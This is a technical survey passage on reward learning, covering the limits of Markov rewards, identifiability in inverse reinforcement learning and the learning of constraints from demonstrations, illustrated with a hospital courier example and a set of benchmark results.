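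Suppose the rule is "at most three passes in a shift of ten trips". Each shift either keeps the rule or breaks it, so the manager can score it by the minutes saved, minus 100 if there were more than three passes. Preferences based on the average of such scores satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A courier who takes the short cut with a probability of 30 per cent on each trip meets the expected budget, yet she makes four or more passes in 35 per cent of shifts. Someone who objects to those shifts wants a limit on each shift rather than on the average. Someone who does want to limit an expectation, such as a regulator who allows a certain average level of pollution, has a goal that no single reward can represent.

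### Other goals without a reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked beyond budgets and considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

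One reward can't always express a constraint. Suppose couriers passing two junctions may keep left at both or right at both, but mustn't mix. If one reward makes both policies optimal, then left and right are equally good at each junction. Keeping left at the first and right at the second must then be optimal too, although it breaks the rule. Bowling and colleagues trace examples of this kind to temporal γ-indifference, since what the courier should do at the second junction depends on what she did at the first. Adding her first turn to the state lets one reward express the rule.

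Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people want done, so these results don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

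They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Ratner and colleagues' method for combining an engineer's separate rewards assumes that a common reward exists, but this result shows that there may not be one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard, under which a reward must rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one on top. They proved that several rewards can be combined into one only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of them. A constraint does not meet this condition unless it makes no difference to the ranking or the two rewards already rank every policy alike. In the courier's case, the hospital ranks 30 per cent above 10 per cent, and 10 per cent above 50. Under a single reward, value changes in a straight line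 with the percentage, so 30 per cent always ranks between the other two or all three are equal. Strict priorities, such as safety first and speed second, generally fail for the same reason. This affects schemes like Arnold and colleagues' hybrid, in which no amount of reward can justify breaking a norm.

The result also covers attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can't reproduce a utility that curves with the total reward, which is how economists usually model risk aversion. Bowling and colleagues give a small example of a risk-sensitive goal. Suppose the lift saves the courier 0 or 1 minute at random, and she then chooses whether to save another minute. If she always saves it, her total is 1 or 2 minutes, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If she saves it only after a slow lift, her total is always 1. A laboratory that wants predictable deliveries, and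 scores each policy by subtracting more than twice the variance from the mean, prefers the second policy. But unless the state records how long the lift took, she can't follow that policy, and no reward defined on the state can make it optimal.

Skalse and Abate call their last group of tasks modal because these tasks depend on what the agent could have done. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Suppose the courier walks the same route in two buildings, but in one of them a door locks behind her. A reward on places and moves gives both trips the same score, although only one follows the instruction. In a single known building, a designer could mark the places with no way back and penalise them, but the marks would become wrong as soon as someone changed a lock.

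Skalse and Abate point out that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They prefer a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, because algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, and the agent's behaviour then depends on how the reward ranks the others.

Using several rewards expands what can be expressed. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of rewards can pick out that set, but it offers no algorithm for checking its more general conditions. Bowling and colleagues note that this added expressiveness requires violating at least one of their axioms.

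### Very large penalties

A single reward with a large enough penalty can enforce a hard constraint, because hard constraints need no randomisation and a reward exists for any policy that never randomises. Defenders of a single reward can reply that most serious rules are hard constraints, but this does not address a budget of 0.3.

The penalty must exceed the most the courier could ever gain from breaking the rule, so the designer has to know that amount. The penalty also determines how much extra time the courier will spend to avoid a risk of breaking the rule. Suppose a crowd in the eight-minute corridor has a 1 per cent chance of pushing her into the ward, and the basement takes nine minutes with no such risk. With a penalty of 50 minutes, she takes the corridor. With a penalty of 1,000, she would walk up to ten extra minutes to avoid the risk. A designer who picks 1,000 simply because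 it is large sets this trade-off unintentionally. An infinite penalty would avoid the trade-off, but it violates continuity and can't rank the options when every route carries some risk.

In the maximum entropy model, no finite penalty reduces a route's probability to zero. With a ten-minute penalty on the six-minute ward route, the courier still takes it about once in 4,000 trips. If the log contains no passes through the ward, the model always predicts slightly more than zero, so every update makes the penalty larger. The penalty's final size depends on when the researcher stops training or how strongly the method discourages large weights.

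### A state that keeps count

The other reply is to add information to the state. With the limit of three passes per shift, the state needs a counter that reads 0, 1, 2, 3 or "more than 3". The reward is 1 for each of the first three passes and −99 for the fourth. A courier who maximises this reward uses the short cut exactly three times, without choosing at random. The counter increases the number of states in a building with 50 places from 50 to 250. If some trips save more time than others, she also needs to know how many trips are left, which brings the total to 2,500, and a second budget would multiply it again.

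Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the penalty itself as the counter. Their agent learns what to do at every penalty level. While it acts, the penalty rises when the agent is behind on a requirement and falls when it is ahead. For the courier, the penalty could rise by 0.07 minutes after each short cut and fall by 0.03 minutes after each trip along the corridor. Starting from zero, she would take the short cut on the first 15 trips, until the penalty passed one minute. After that, she would take it on exactly three trips in every ten.

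They proved that this approach meets every requirement in the long run, with a total reward close to the best possible. In a simulation with four areas that needed 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the targets over 200,000 steps. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the children may have two weeks of noise first, as the first 15 trips show. The weight on each requirement also has to keep changing for as long as the agent works, because the policy it is following at any moment may not meet the requirements by itself. During training the agent treats the weight as fixed, so it isn't maximising one unchanging reward in the usual sense.

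The most general version of this reply lets the reward depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are then enough for such a reward to exist, because the reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step brings. The agent must remember its entire history, and Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Ten trips with two routes each have 1,024 possible histories, and twenty trips have over a million. Even a reward that depends on the entire history can't express a limit on an expectation, because that limit violates the independence axiom.

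A counter avoids the explosion, but only if the researcher knows what to count. An engineer who writes the rule already knows this, but a researcher who has only the courier's log must guess that passes matter, that they add up over a shift, and when each shift begins. Kasenberg and colleagues raised the same problem for norms that refer to the past.

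## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal

Even when a suitable reward exists, many other rewards may fit the courier's log equally well. The maximum entropy model rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because a courier with nothing to gain would choose her turns at random, but a subtler ambiguity remains.

### Two accounts of the same courier

Suppose the courier is always either at the ward desk or in the laboratory, and at each step she chooses where to be next. She follows the maximum entropy model with a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives two possible rewards for each choice.

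| Where she is | Where she goes next | "Being there" | "Arriving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | Desk | 0 | 0 |
| Desk | Laboratory | 0 | 9 |
| Laboratory | Laboratory | 1 | 0 |
| Laboratory | Desk | 1 | −9 |

She chooses the laboratory 71 per cent of the time under either reward, wherever she is. The "being there" column suggests that she likes working in the laboratory, while the "arriving" column suggests that she gets nothing from being there but loves arriving and hates leaving.

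The columns differ by what researchers call potential shaping. It takes any number Φ(s) for each state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Here Φ is 0 at the desk and 10 in the laboratory, so staying in the laboratory earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Whatever she gains on entering a state, she pays back at the next step. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except −Φ for the state where she started. All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, which changes neither their ranking nor their probabilities. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies.

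Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains open when the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model in a known environment. Every reward that produces her policy π has the form

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states, P gives their probabilities, and λ is 1/β, which they take as known. The function v is the long-run value of each state. Her choices reveal nothing about it, so the researcher can pick any v and will get one reward that fits perfectly.

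That leaves one free number per state. In a building with 50 places and four directions at each, there are 200 unknown rewards, and even a complete record of the courier's habits gives only 150 independent probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value in situations the demonstrator never encounters.

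### Watching in more than one environment

The "being there" and "arriving" rewards produce the same behaviour only at a discount factor of 0.9. A less patient colleague with the same reward as the courier but a discount factor of 0.5 would choose the laboratory 62 per cent of the time if the reward is for being there, and 99 per cent of the time if it is for arriving. We can therefore tell which reward is right by comparing her log with the courier's.

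Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies usually determine the reward up to a constant added to every step. The constant doesn't change the best policy in their setting, where decisions go on forever, but it would matter for trips that end, because a bonus for every step favours longer routes.

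"Sufficiently different" was hard to check until Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) made it a routine calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each demonstrator leaves one unknown number per state, and requiring both to have the same reward gives one equation for every state and action. The reward is identifiable if these equations leave only the constant undetermined, which a computer can check from the rank of a matrix. The condition held in all 100 randomly generated problems they tested, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held on a grid of 100 squares, both when the two demonstrators had different rates of random moves (20 and 40 per cent) and when they differed only in their discount factors.

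The calculation can also show that two environments aren't enough to identify the true reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why in terms of shaping. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first building and another in the second produces the same new reward, that reward explains both logs just as well as the true reward does.

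Some parts of a reward cannot be identified however many people we watch. Suppose the state includes the weather, which no courier can change. A bonus for every rainy minute raises the total reward of all her policies equally, so nothing she does in any building can reveal it. Rolland and colleagues proved that a variable like this always prevents full identification, but it does not always prevent good predictions. In a grid with wind, demonstrations under four different wind patterns did not determine the reward, but every reward that fitted them also gave the best policy under new patterns.

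They also studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The reward was unidentifiable until they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment). With that assumption, they recovered it exactly. A short list of features therefore makes a composite reward much easier to identify, provided the list is correct.

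These results also assume that the demonstrators share a reward. A hospital could compare its couriers' trips before and after a lift breaks down, but if the breakdown makes them more anxious about time, the two sets of trips reflect different rewards. Fitting one reward to both would then give a precise estimate of a shared reward that doesn't exist.

### Forbidden, unattractive or out of the way

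Demonstrations also leave constraints ambiguous. If the courier never enters the archive, it may be closed to her, she may dislike it, or it may not be on the way to anywhere she goes. Avoiding a place is evidence of a rule only if she had a reason to enter it.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to define the set of feasible constraints, meaning all the cost functions that explain the demonstrator's policy given the nominal reward, without penalising more than they need to. For each state and action, they compute the advantage, which is the extra reward she would get by taking that action once and then going back to her usual policy. There are three cases:

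- If she takes the action, its expected cost, including what follows, equals that of her usual behaviour.
- If she never takes it although its advantage is positive, its expected cost must be higher than that.
- If she never takes it and its advantage is zero or negative, its expected cost is no higher.

Suppose the courier always uses the eight-minute corridor and the constraint is hard.

| Route | Minutes | Advantage | Feasible cost |
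|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 6 | +2 | Any positive number |
| Corridor | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Basement | 9 | −1 | 0 |

The cost of the ward can be any positive number, because every positive number gives the same prohibition. A soft constraint allows more freedom, because the formula for its cost has an extra term with the same form as potential shaping. A cost can therefore move from one step of a trip to another without any visible effect.

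The basement gets a zero because Yue and colleagues chose to look for the fewest penalties that explain what the courier did. The basement may well be closed too, but she had no reason to go there. In two of their four test grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones because some of the forbidden squares made no difference to the demonstrator.

The researchers' informal account and their formal definition handle ties differently. If a second corridor also takes eight minutes and the courier never uses it, that corridor is forbidden under the informal account but has no cost under the formal definition. The formal version is safer, because a perfect optimiser has no reason to use both corridors. It applies only if the constraint is hard or the demonstrator never randomises, so it doesn't cover a courier with a soft budget who takes the short cut on three trips in ten.

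### Learning by exploring

A learner that doesn't know the building can't tell which routes are tempting. If the ward route turned out to take ten minutes, the courier's avoidance of it would mean nothing. Yue and colleagues therefore let the learner explore, recording where each action leads and what the demonstrator would do in each place. They proved a bound on the error in the estimated costs that shrinks with the number of visits, and designed two ways of choosing where to go:

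- BEAR heads for the places where the bound on the error is largest.
- PCSE does the same, but considers only policies that might turn out to be optimal, with a high reward and an estimated cost near the budget.

For BEAR, halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the bound on the number of samples. The bound also grows as the smallest positive advantage shrinks, because the learner must then measure rewards more precisely to tell whether an avoided action would have earned more reward. In the grids, PCSE needed the fewest samples of six exploration strategies, though all six ended with similar performance.

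Exploration brings the estimated set of feasible constraints close to the exact set, but the exact set still contains many cost functions, and more exploration cannot narrow it to one. To do that, the learner needs other evidence, such as demonstrations from people with different goals.

Exploring can also mean breaking the rule, because someone has to walk through the ward to time it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by using only safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves. They use the model to generate paths that are close to the demonstrated ones but would have earned more reward, and treat these as evidence of a constraint, much as Chou and colleagues do. On simulated robots, they report safer behaviour with less data than existing methods that learn from fixed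 data. Their main method still needs a known reward, and it depends on the learned model being accurate just beyond the demonstrated paths.

### When nobody knows the reward or the rules

If both the reward and the constraints are unknown, "tempting" has no meaning. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, showed that a learner can still act safely without learning either. They assume that several demonstrators have different aims but keep within the same budgets, and that every cost is a weighted sum of known features.

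Suppose one courier averages 0.3 ward passes and 1 lift ride per trip, and another averages 0.1 passes and 3 rides. A robot that copies each of them half the time averages 0.2 passes and 2 rides. If both couriers are safe, meaning they stay within a limit on some weighted sum of passes and rides, the robot is safe too, because its weighted sum is the average of theirs. This holds even if the couriers are bad at their jobs, and nobody needs to know the weights, the limit or what either courier wanted.

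The method, CoCoRL, allows exactly the policies whose feature totals match those of some mixture of demonstrations and, given a new reward, looks for the best of them. Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set is safe in general, because for any policy outside this set, there are rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrators behaved optimally but the policy violates a constraint. A robot that averaged 0.1 passes and 1 ride would be outside the set, although it makes no more passes or rides than either courier. The hidden constraint might require rides plus ten times passes to total at least 4. Both couriers average 4, but the robot averages 2.

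With enough demonstrations, the best policy in the set eventually achieves as much reward as the best safe policy, provided that the demonstrators are optimal, their rewards are weighted sums of the features, and future tasks come from the same source. How many demonstrations are enough depends heavily on how well people optimise. For example, with three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a safe region with eight corners, the formulas for 95 per cent confidence give about 810 demonstrations from perfect optimisers and about 54 trillion from noisy ones with β = 1. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and in a driving simulation about 200 demonstrations were enough for a high reward. With fewer, the program sometimes failed to find any policy in the small safe set, and the car waited at the junction.

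A learner might instead give each courier a separate reward and fit one reward correction to all of them. Lindner and colleagues proved that such a correction may not exist, even when the rewards are known. Suppose the budget allows the short cut on three trips in ten, and the short cut is worth 1 to one courier and 3 to another. Without a budget, taking it on 30 per cent of trips is optimal only if the short cut and the corridor are equally rewarding. That requires a correction of −1 for the first courier and −3 for the second, so no single correction works for both, even though they have the same budget.

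CoCoRL's safety guarantee depends on the demonstrations and the features. One courier who breaks the rules can make the whole set unsafe, and a learner cannot infer a rule about noise if its features count only passes and lift rides.

### When people make systematic mistakes

Nearly all these results assume that the researcher has the right model of how people turn aims into actions. Suppose the lift takes five minutes and the stairs take four, but the courier believes that the lift takes three. If she minds only the time, with a reward of −1 per minute, she takes the lift on 73 per cent of trips. A learner that uses the true times would predict 27 per cent from the same reward. It can match her choices only by adding a reward for taking the lift, equal to two minutes of her time. Data from more trips would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

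*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which models of the demonstrator are robust to such errors. It finds that a model of perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value. It is robust to many kinds of misspecification, meaning that the inferred reward still leads to the right optimal policies. The maximum causal entropy model falls in between. None of the standard models is robust to the wrong transition probabilities or the wrong discount factor. In the two-place example, a learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.5 when the true one was 0.9 would infer that being in the laboratory is worth 1.8 instead of 1.

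Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then concluded that a very mild misspecification can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. These results show what can happen, and a particular mistake may do little damage. But a researcher usually can't tell from the log how much damage a mistake has done, because the wrong model may fit the log perfectly, as it does in the lift example.

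Constraint learners face the same problem. If the courier wrongly believed that the stairs took 15 minutes, she would almost never use them, and a learner with the true times would infer that they were closed.

### Can simplicity separate values from errors?

A researcher could try to learn people's mistakes along with their aims, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. Any reward fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner. Here are four accounts of the same courier.

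| Account | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Quick trips and quiet children | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| Fixed list | Nothing | Follows a list of turns |
| One step ahead | To make exactly the turns she makes | Takes the best-rewarded turn each time |
| Reversed | Slow trips and noisy children | Does the opposite of what would help her |

Watching her in more buildings helps with potential shaping, but needn't help here, because a suitable planner can account for anything she does there. Scientists usually deal with such excess freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner, and their argument has three steps:

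1. Any account that fits must produce the courier's policy when we apply the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few lines of code produce the "fixed list" and "one step ahead" accounts, so both are among the shortest possible.
3. Adding two minus signs turns the sensible account into the reversed one, so these have almost the same length.

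Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. This result holds for any programming language that expresses these basic operations briefly, but not for every language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

The researchers also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the "fixed list" and "one step ahead" accounts. A description of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so an account has to settle many questions that the policy leaves open. The conjecture is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has written down a complete sensible account of anyone.

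Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's aims or rationality that observation alone can't supply. The maximum entropy model makes one such assumption, that people tend towards what they want, and this excludes the reversed account. Ordinary IRL can still be useful, but part of its answer comes from the assumed planner, and behaviour alone can't confirm that the planner is right.

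### Is a simple reward with constraints just a preference for simplicity?

Scobee and Sastry add as few constraints as they can, and Yue and colleagues build the same preference into their definition. Both attribute whatever the nominal reward can't explain to constraints, though it might be due to mistakes or other motives. In the constraint version of the "fixed list" account, forbidding every action except the ones the courier took explains her trips under any nominal reward, even one for going slowly. Preferring fewer forbidden places excludes that explanation, but the count depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. "The ward" is one item on a list of places, whereas "anywhere that a trolley would wake someone" might be thirty.

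However, these methods don't rely on simplicity alone. They take the nominal reward as given and assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which are both normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Fixing a penalty for each minute rules out the reversed account. Simplicity is then needed only to choose among constraints, and that choice has consequences that can be checked. If the ward is the only closed place, the courier should use the basement as soon as it becomes the quickest route.

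The second answer better describes how the methods work, but it justifies them only where the nominal reward and the assumption of a near-optimal demonstrator are credible. For people, "simple aims and many rules" is a substantial claim about human motivation, and the fact that it yields a short description is little evidence that it is true. The hospital could ask the courier why she avoids the ward, but her answer would not settle everything. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

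## Tests in the environment where the model was learned

A hospital that only wants its samples delivered doesn't need to know the courier's true motives. It can train a robot on her log, then check how quickly the robot works and whether it stays out of the ward. Researchers have run many such tests on simulated robots, but they use "IRL" for different methods.

### Three methods with similar names

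| Method | Given | Learned | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IRL | No reward | The whole reward, r | r |
| Reward correction | The task reward, r | A penalty, c | r − c |
| ICRL | The task reward, r, and a budget | A cost, c, and its multiplier, λ | r − λc, with λ adjusted to meet the budget |

Plain IRL has to infer from the log that the courier wants to arrive quickly, whereas the other two methods start with a reward of minus one per minute and only have to learn about the ward.

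Most studies compare a reward correction with ICRL and leave out plain IRL. Anwar and colleagues did this when they tested their method against GAIL-Constraint, as did Gaurav and colleagues. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first common benchmark for the comparison. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) then used the benchmark's robots to argue that IRL is enough, but its "IRL" keeps the known task reward and learns a correction. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also examines whether a classic reward-learning algorithm can learn constraints as part of the reward.

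Research on plain IRL often has no constraints to find. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022), for example, compares its algorithm only with imitation learning and other IRL methods. An exception is *ILCL* (2025), on constraints that involve time, which compares ICRL with two methods that learn a whole reward. The researchers gave those two methods extra features to make the reward easier to learn. They also included a hybrid from *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), which learns a task reward that explains as much of the behaviour as possible and treats the remainder as the constraint. Zhang and colleagues compare their method only with versions of ICRL that learn from fixed data.

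### A benchmark with known constraints

Nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers observe, so Liu and colleagues invented constraints and used constrained reinforcement learning to train expert agents to obey them. They ran the trained agents and kept only the trajectories without violations. The learners received these trajectories and the task reward, but not the true constraint. The demonstrations don't necessarily earn the highest possible reward, and on some easier tasks the learners outperformed the agent trained with the true constraint.

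Five of the tasks use simulated robots with a limit on position. HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker must not go more than three units behind their starting point, and Swimmer must not go more than half a unit ahead. The fifth robot, a cart that balances a pole, earns 0.1 per step on the right and up to 1 per step on the left, but it must not move more than 0.015 units to the left. The researchers set each limit so that an agent unaware of it would tend to break it to earn more reward.

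The other two tasks use recordings from German motorways, divided into 3,041 scenarios. The agent drives one car among the recorded vehicles. In one task it must stay below 144 km/h, and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The expert is again a trained agent, so the human drivers supply only the traffic. Liu and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With a limit of 126 km/h, the car was already too fast at the start of many scenarios. With required gaps of 40 or 60 metres, even an agent that was given the rule often left the road to keep its distance.

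The benchmark scores the agent trained with the learned constraint on two measures:

- Violation rate: the share of episodes with at least one violation.
- Feasible reward: the total reward earned before the first violation.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods. One was a reward correction with the same design as GAIL-Constraint. The other three were a simple classifier, Anwar and colleagues' method, and a new variational method, all of which learned a separate cost and used a multiplier. The variational method learns a probability distribution for how acceptable each action is, instead of a single number. The agent has to satisfy constraints drawn from this distribution, which makes it cautious where the demonstrations leave it unclear whether an action is acceptable.

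The table shows feasible reward, followed by violation rate. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Reward correction | Classifier | Anwar's method | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,478 / 0% | 870 / 47% | 3,025 / 40% | 3,806 / 0% |
| Ant | 7,214 / 0% | 11,956 / 0% | 8,546 / 0% | 13,670 / 2% |
| Pole balancing | 0.9 / 100% | 5.7 / 58% | 1.0 / 73% | 6.6 / 39% |
| Walker | 28 / 0% | 49 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% |
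| Swimmer | 578 / 42% | 142 / 84% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% |
| Motorway, speed | −19.3 / 14% | −0.3 / 33% | 1.0 / 31% | −0.9 / 24% |
| Motorway, distance | −17.0 / 19% | 3.8 / 33% | 2.2 / 41% | 4.6 / 31% |

The variational method earned the most reward on four of the seven tasks, but it broke the limit in more than 30 per cent of episodes on three of them. All the methods did badly at pole balancing. An agent that kept the pole up in the best permitted position for all 100 steps would earn close to 100, but the best learner earned 6.6.

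On the motorway, the reward correction had the lowest violation rates but by far the lowest rewards, because its car left the road far more often than the others. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding penalties directly to the reward can make an agent much worse at its task. The robot results are less clear. The correction had lower violation rates and higher rewards than Anwar and colleagues' method on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but lower rewards on Ant and Walker.

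Chance also affects these rankings. On HalfCheetah, Anwar and colleagues' method had a violation rate of 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report that many differences are statistically significant, but each of their tests compares repeated runs of agents from a single training seed. Such a test can show that two trained agents differ, but it provides much less evidence about whether the same method would perform better after retraining.

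#### Harder demonstrations, noise and two rules at once

The researchers then made the HalfCheetah experts act at random some of the time, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories contained violations. As this share rose, the learners broke the limit more often and earned less reward. The performance of the reward correction and the classifier declined most. Anwar and colleagues' method did best, though its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent.

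Moderate random disturbances to the robots' movements did little harm, and they even helped both the classifier and the method of Anwar and colleagues learn stricter constraints and break the true limit less often. When the motorway expert had to obey both the speed and the distance rule, the learners' violation rates stayed about the same but their rewards fell considerably. The learners also collided often.

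A separate test on four small grids compared the learned constraints with the true ones. Most methods produced behaviour close to the expert's, but they usually prohibited more squares than the true constraints did.

### How the multiplier disappears

Knowing the task reward should make the learner's job easier than in plain IRL. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post about Hugessen and colleagues' work, points out that ICRL may instead make it harder, because it puts a constrained problem inside the learning loop. ICRL then consists of three nested searches: for a cost function c, for a multiplier λ, and for the policy π that is best under the reward r − λc. The learner wants a cost and multiplier that make the expert look as good as possible compared with that policy. In other words, it maximises

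J(E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

where J is the expected total of the combined reward and E is the expert's policy.

Hugessen and colleagues proved that the search for λ is unnecessary if costs can be rescaled freely. The argument has four steps:

1. The cost and the multiplier affect the result only through their product, λc.
2. If the learner may multiply any cost function by any positive number, then λc is itself a cost function it could have chosen.
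3. Anything the learner can achieve with a cost and a multiplier, it can therefore achieve with a cost alone. The reverse also holds, since it can always set λ to 1.
4. Two searches remain, one for the cost and one for the policy. This is ordinary IRL with a reward of r − c in which r stays fixed.

Suppose cutting through the ward saves the courier two minutes. A cost of 1 per pass with a multiplier of 3 makes the ward route one minute worse than the corridor, and so does a cost of 3 with no multiplier. But if the cost comes from a network whose output can't exceed 1, as in Anwar and colleagues' method, the cost alone offsets at most one of the two minutes saved. The ward is still the better route, so the learner needs the multiplier.

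In their explanation of the theorem, Hugessen and colleagues say that solving the penalised problem with the right multiplier solves the constrained problem exactly. Szepesvári calls this belief the scalarization fallacy. It does little harm in the robot tests, because the limits there are hard and a large enough penalty keeps the robot from breaking them.

The theorem also doesn't show which version is easier to train. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) reports a test on a game with two kinds of constraint, horizontal and cyclic. The full method averaged 0.045 horizontal and 0.042 cyclic violations per game. Two variants with the multiplier fixed at 1.05 were less effective overall but did very well on the cyclic constraints.

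### Reward correction against ICRL on five robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested their reward correction on the benchmark's five robots, with five training seeds for each. They compared it with GAIL-Constraint and Anwar and colleagues' method, using Liu and colleagues' versions of both. The basic correction kept each penalty between 0 and 20. To combine results across robots, the researchers divided each robot's feasible reward by its expert's, then calculated four summary statistics, including the mean and median.

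The basic correction broke the limits less often than ICRL, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four statistics. It generally earned more reward too, but not always significantly. The researchers then made three changes:

- They replaced the fixed range with a training term that discourages penalties on anything the expert did. This produced the largest gain in reward, especially on Walker, with a small and insignificant rise in violations.
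- They trained separate networks, known as critics, to predict future reward and future penalties. The task reward never changes during training, but the penalties do.
- They periodically reset the last layer of a network so that it could adapt to new penalties. When they used separate critics, they reset only the one for penalties.

Adding either separate critics or resets alone to the first change didn't help. Adding both helped slightly, perhaps because the reward critic could keep what it had learned while the penalty critic adapted. With all three changes, the correction earned significantly more reward than ICRL on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three.

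The advantage was less consistent for individual robots. On three of the five, at least one version of the correction clearly earned more reward than ICRL with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. Testing several versions also made it more likely that one would do better by chance.

They repeated the HalfCheetah test with unsafe trajectories making up 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the demonstrations. GAIL-Constraint earned no feasible reward at any level. The improved correction earned more than ICRL at all three, but the difference was significant only at 20 per cent. The improved correction and ICRL both had violation rates near zero. Liu and colleagues had measured a violation rate of 40 per cent for ICRL on the same robot with clean demonstrations, so its results vary a great deal between studies.

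Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. They used the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm to train policies for their correction but proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the ICRL method, so some of the correction's lead may come from SAC. They also tried ICRL with SAC, but none of six combinations of learning rates worked consistently across the robots. This may be because the multiplier makes training harder or because their version needed more work, since Kim and colleagues had used SAC for a similar method with extra steps to stabilise it.

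Hugessen and colleagues conclude that some forms of IRL can compete with ICRL. They don't claim that IRL is always better, and they stress how much their results vary from run to run. The evidence supports their narrower conclusion. It also undermines the idea that ICRL beat GAIL-Constraint in earlier tests because of its multiplier, since a better-designed correction did well without one.

### Learning from a person at a keyboard

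*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) used demonstrations from a person instead of from trained expert agents. The person steered simulated vehicles through four tasks: reaching a goal among hazards, circling within boundaries, pressing buttons and pushing an object. Each method received 40 demonstrations per task and was trained with three seeds.

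Their own method, SafeQIL, learns no explicit constraint. A network estimates the probability φ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations, and the agent's reward at each step is roughly

φ × (task reward) + (1 − φ) × ln φ

With a task reward of 1, a familiar state with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89, a doubtful one with φ = 0.5 is worth 0.15, and an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. SafeQIL also lowers its estimate of an unfamiliar state's long-run value if that estimate exceeds the value of a matching demonstrated state. SafeQIL is closer to a reward correction than to ICRL, though it also scales down the task reward in unfamiliar states.

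Papadopoulos and Vouros compared it with the variational method, Anwar and colleagues' method in two settings, and a version of GAIL that is not given the task reward. This version of GAIL is the closest to plain IRL. The table shows average reward, followed by average safety cost per episode.

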